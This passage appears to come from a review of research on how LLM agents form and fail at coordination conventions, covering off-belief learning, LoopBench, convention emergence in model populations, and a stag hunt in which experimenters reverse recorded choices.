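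The instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions fixed Cat and Dog but lowered the agents' scores by 27 to 46 points in the longer games. It is good advice in round one, but by round two the players have a reason to use the square for blue, and the agents still revealed the lever in every round. Hayler and colleagues call this under-coordination and consider it less harmful than relying on a convention that the partner doesn't share. They also had a language model search for a better instruction, which produced a shorter one telling agents to prefer actions that make sense under several of a partner's possible interpretations. Across the games as a whole, this version helped Grok more than the hand-written one did.

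Code agents often assumed a convention instead of forming one. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, Grok 4.1 Fast matched the signals to the levers in the order the prompt listed them, so the square meant blue. Gemini 3 Pro sorted both alphabetically, so the circle meant blue. The programs never changed these mappings in response to earlier rounds. If one plays Alice and the other plays Bob, Bob guesses wrong ten times in a row and they lose 100 points, although one round is enough to discover the mistake. Over all five models, programs averaged 96 points with themselves and 25 with programs by other models. Revealing every time would have earned twice as much as the 25.

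When the wiring was hidden, Gemini's programs did use the record of earlier rounds. They followed the three steps above and scored exactly 90.5, even when paired with a separately written partner.

### Why off-belief learning would discard the convention

An agent can avoid fragile conventions by not inferring anything from its partner's choices. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into a training method. The agent starts from a fixed policy $\pi_0$, usually one that acts at random. It then learns a policy $\pi_1$ that is best under the assumption that $\pi_0$ produced all past actions and $\pi_1$ will produce all future ones. The agent can therefore plan on a competent partner in later moves without reading a hidden meaning into earlier ones.

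In Cat and Dog, this leads to the safe play. An Alice who acts at random switches the light on equally often for a cat and a dog, so Bob still has even odds between the two after seeing the light. Alice therefore expects Bob to ignore the light, and she removes the wall.

In the ten-round game, the same assumption prevents the players from learning. Suppose that Alice has sent a square in every round where blue was right and a circle in every round where red was right. In the last round she sends a square. An off-belief Bob computes

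$$P(\text{blue}\mid\text{square}) = \frac{\tfrac12\,P_0(\text{square}\mid\text{blue})}{\tfrac12\,P_0(\text{square}\mid\text{blue})+\tfrac12\,P_0(\text{square}\mid\text{red})} = \frac12,$$

where $P_0$ gives the probabilities under the random policy. The two conditional probabilities are equal, and the nine earlier rounds don't change them, because Bob has to treat the perfect pattern as a coincidence. Guessing is worth nothing on average, so Alice does best to reveal the lever every time, for a total of 50 points. Hayler and colleagues point out this parallel with their own instruction.

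Repeating the method with $\pi_1$ in place of the random policy would make agents interpret past actions as the choices of a sensible partner, but it wouldn't restore the convention either. Bob ignores the signals under $\pi_1$, so Alice has no reason to prefer one signal for blue and the other for red. Her signals would remain uninformative after any number of repetitions.

Hu and colleagues prove that, unlike self-play, the method always leads to the same policy from the same starting point, so independently trained agents can rely on that policy. In Hanabi, agents that drew no inferences from their partners' choices still scored 20.92 out of 25. The method is therefore sensible for agents meeting for the first time, but it gives up what they could gain by playing together for longer.

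### Newer models and more reasoning

Hayler and colleagues found that more reasoning did not reliably raise models' scores in Cat and Dog. GPT-5 mini's average fell from 3.23 points with low reasoning effort to 0.86 with high effort. When it reasoned for longer, it was more likely to reason its way to a convention and assume that its partner had done the same, instead of noticing that they shared none. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 1.20, −0.75 and 0.41 at low, medium and high effort, but the standard errors were about 1, so there is no clear trend.

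Three newer models improved with effort. The table shows how often each removed the wall when playing Alice:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2, even though it is more capable overall. Similarly, the small open model Qwen3-14B nearly always made the safe choice, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking switched the light on for both animals.

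These tests measure caution in a single round. The newer models didn't play the ten-round games, where caution isn't enough. An agent that always reveals the lever would do perfectly in Cat and Dog but lose 40 points in Ad-Hoc Conventions.

### Getting out of a loop

More reasoning did seem to help in a game where agents can see their failures in the record. In *LoopBench*, Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues (2025) arranged 3, 5 or 11 agents in a circle and had each repeatedly choose one of two colours, trying to differ from both neighbours. Because the number of agents is odd, at least one neighbouring pair always has the same colour, so the best outcome is a single conflict. If all the agents start with the same colour and switch whenever they see a conflict, they change colour together every round and never make progress.

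Each agent saw its own and its neighbours' past colours. It could also write private notes and read them in the next round. Parsaee and colleagues ran each setting five times for 15 steps, and scored agents on how close they stayed to a single conflict. A score of 100% means one conflict throughout, and 0% means no improvement on the start:

| Agents | 3 in the circle | 5 in the circle | 11 in the circle |
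|---|---|---|---|
| o3, an OpenAI reasoning model | 72.5% | 57.5% | 69.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.2% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| Simple rule: update with probability 0.3 | 75.0% | 80.0% | 83.2% |
| Random colours every round | 68.8% | 54.4% | 50.0% |

GPT-4.1 Nano barely improved on the starting position, and Parsaee and colleagues report that GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini also failed to escape their loops. The o3 agents escaped, but in the two smaller circles they scored only three or four points more than random colours, and the simple rule outscored them in every setting. Their advantage was that they kept a good position once they reached it. They almost never increased the number of conflicts, while the simple rule did so in 7% to 11% of steps.

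The private notes suggest how the o3 agents got out. They began with the greedy rule of choosing a colour that their neighbours weren't using. After several rounds of switching together, some wrote that they would wait one turn before changing. Waiting helps only if some agents wait and others don't. In the triangle, for example, a round in which all three wait or all three switch achieves nothing, but any other combination leaves exactly one conflict. If each switches with probability 0.3, as in the simple rule, this happens with probability

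$$1 - 0.7^3 - 0.3^3 = 0.63.$$

The o3 agents had no such probability in their prompt, but the randomness in their output could produce the same effect. When Parsaee and colleagues gave o3-mini the notes from a successful o3 run, it escaped in two of three trials on the triangle. This suggests that a model may be able to follow a strategy it can't discover by itself.

In a few further trials, GPT-5.1 proposed that the agent with the smallest ID number should switch while the others stay. This solves the triangle in one step, but it relies on the unique ID numbers that Parsaee and colleagues had included in the prompts. GPT-5.1 used the history only to recognize that it needed a way to break the tie.

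### Conventions in a population of models

The agents in LoopBench always had the same neighbours, but Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested groups in which partners kept changing. In most runs, 24 copies of a model met in random pairs and each chose one of ten letters. They gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last five meetings, and the order in which the letters were listed changed every time. The prompt described a game with a single partner, so the agents didn't know they belonged to a population.

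All four models that Ashery and colleagues tested settled on a common letter, three of them by round 15. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. This fits the adaptive view of how conventions arise.

The agents mostly followed a simple rule. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, Llama 3.1 70B repeated its choice 99.4% of the time after a success and switched to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time after a failure. This rule alone can't produce a convention, because when an agent that chose Q meets one that chose M, they swap letters and the number of agents using each letter stays the same. The convergence must therefore come from exceptions to the rule and from what agents remember of earlier meetings.

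After two meetings, Llama no longer treated the letters alike. An agent that had failed twice, choosing one letter and then the other, returned to its first choice with probability 0.85 if that was M but only 0.45 if it was Q. The two histories differ only in the names of the letters, so a structural protocol would have to give both the same probability of returning.

This preference appeared only once the agents had a history. With an empty memory, Llama chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from even odds. By the third meeting, the share had risen to 56.3%. Agents then saw M more often in successful rounds, which reinforced the preference. Testing a single agent without a history would not have revealed which letter a population was likely to adopt.

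The same unequal treatment determines how stable a convention is. Ashery and colleagues started some populations from full agreement and added agents that always chose the other letter. A single such agent could change the convention in a population of 48 Llama 3 70B agents, while with Llama 2 70B it could take two thirds of the population. Llama 3.1 agents sometimes abandoned the less favoured letter without outside pressure. In Young's theory, rare mistakes favour neither side of the pavement because the two conventions are mirror images. The two letters are not mirror images for these models, even though their payoffs are identical.

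### When the record doesn't match the choices

All these agents could trust that the record showed what their partners had chosen. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, removed this guarantee in a repeated stag hunt. In their main setting, five copies of a model choose in turn between stag and hare, and the hunt succeeds if at least three choose stag. Choosing stag earns 4 points if the hunt succeeds and nothing if it fails, while choosing hare always earns 2. Agents can read all earlier choices, along with a one-sentence justification for each.

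The experimenters secretly picked some agents and reversed every choice they made. If such an agent chose stag, the record showed hare with a newly written justification, and the game also counted the choice as hare. The other agents didn't know this was happening.

| Agents with reversed choices | Hunts that would succeed by the original choices | Hunts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 97% | 97% |
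| 4 of 5 | 78% | 12% |

Most of the collapse in the last column comes directly from the experimenters' reversals rather than from a breakdown of trust. If all five agents choose stag and the experimenters reverse four of those choices, only one stag hunter remains and the hunt fails. The agents themselves became only somewhat more cautious.

The agents' choices depended on the earlier choices they could see. Across the games, an agent whose visible predecessors had all chosen stag was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag than one whose visible predecessors had all chosen hare. The visible record predicted the remaining agents' choices better than the hidden original choices did when the experimenters reversed the choices shown for three or four of the five agents, but worse when they reversed only one or two.

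It was reasonable for the agents to follow the record, because it accurately showed the actions that counted towards success and was misleading only about what the other agents had intended. An agent that sees a row of hare actions should expect the hunt to fail, regardless of who caused them. Testing for misplaced trust would require falsifying the record while leaving the actions unchanged, which Liu and colleagues leave for future work. Their games lasted at most four rounds, and the study had no matching five-player games without reversals for comparison.

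Knowing what happened in earlier rounds only slightly improved predictions of the agents' choices. Liu and colleagues compared those choices with a simple rule that estimates the chance of success from the current round's visible choices and hunts stag if the odds are good enough. The rule matched the agents' choices 82.9% of the time, and a version that also carried over information from previous rounds matched them 84.6% of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the seven models, each rule matched only about 62% of choices.
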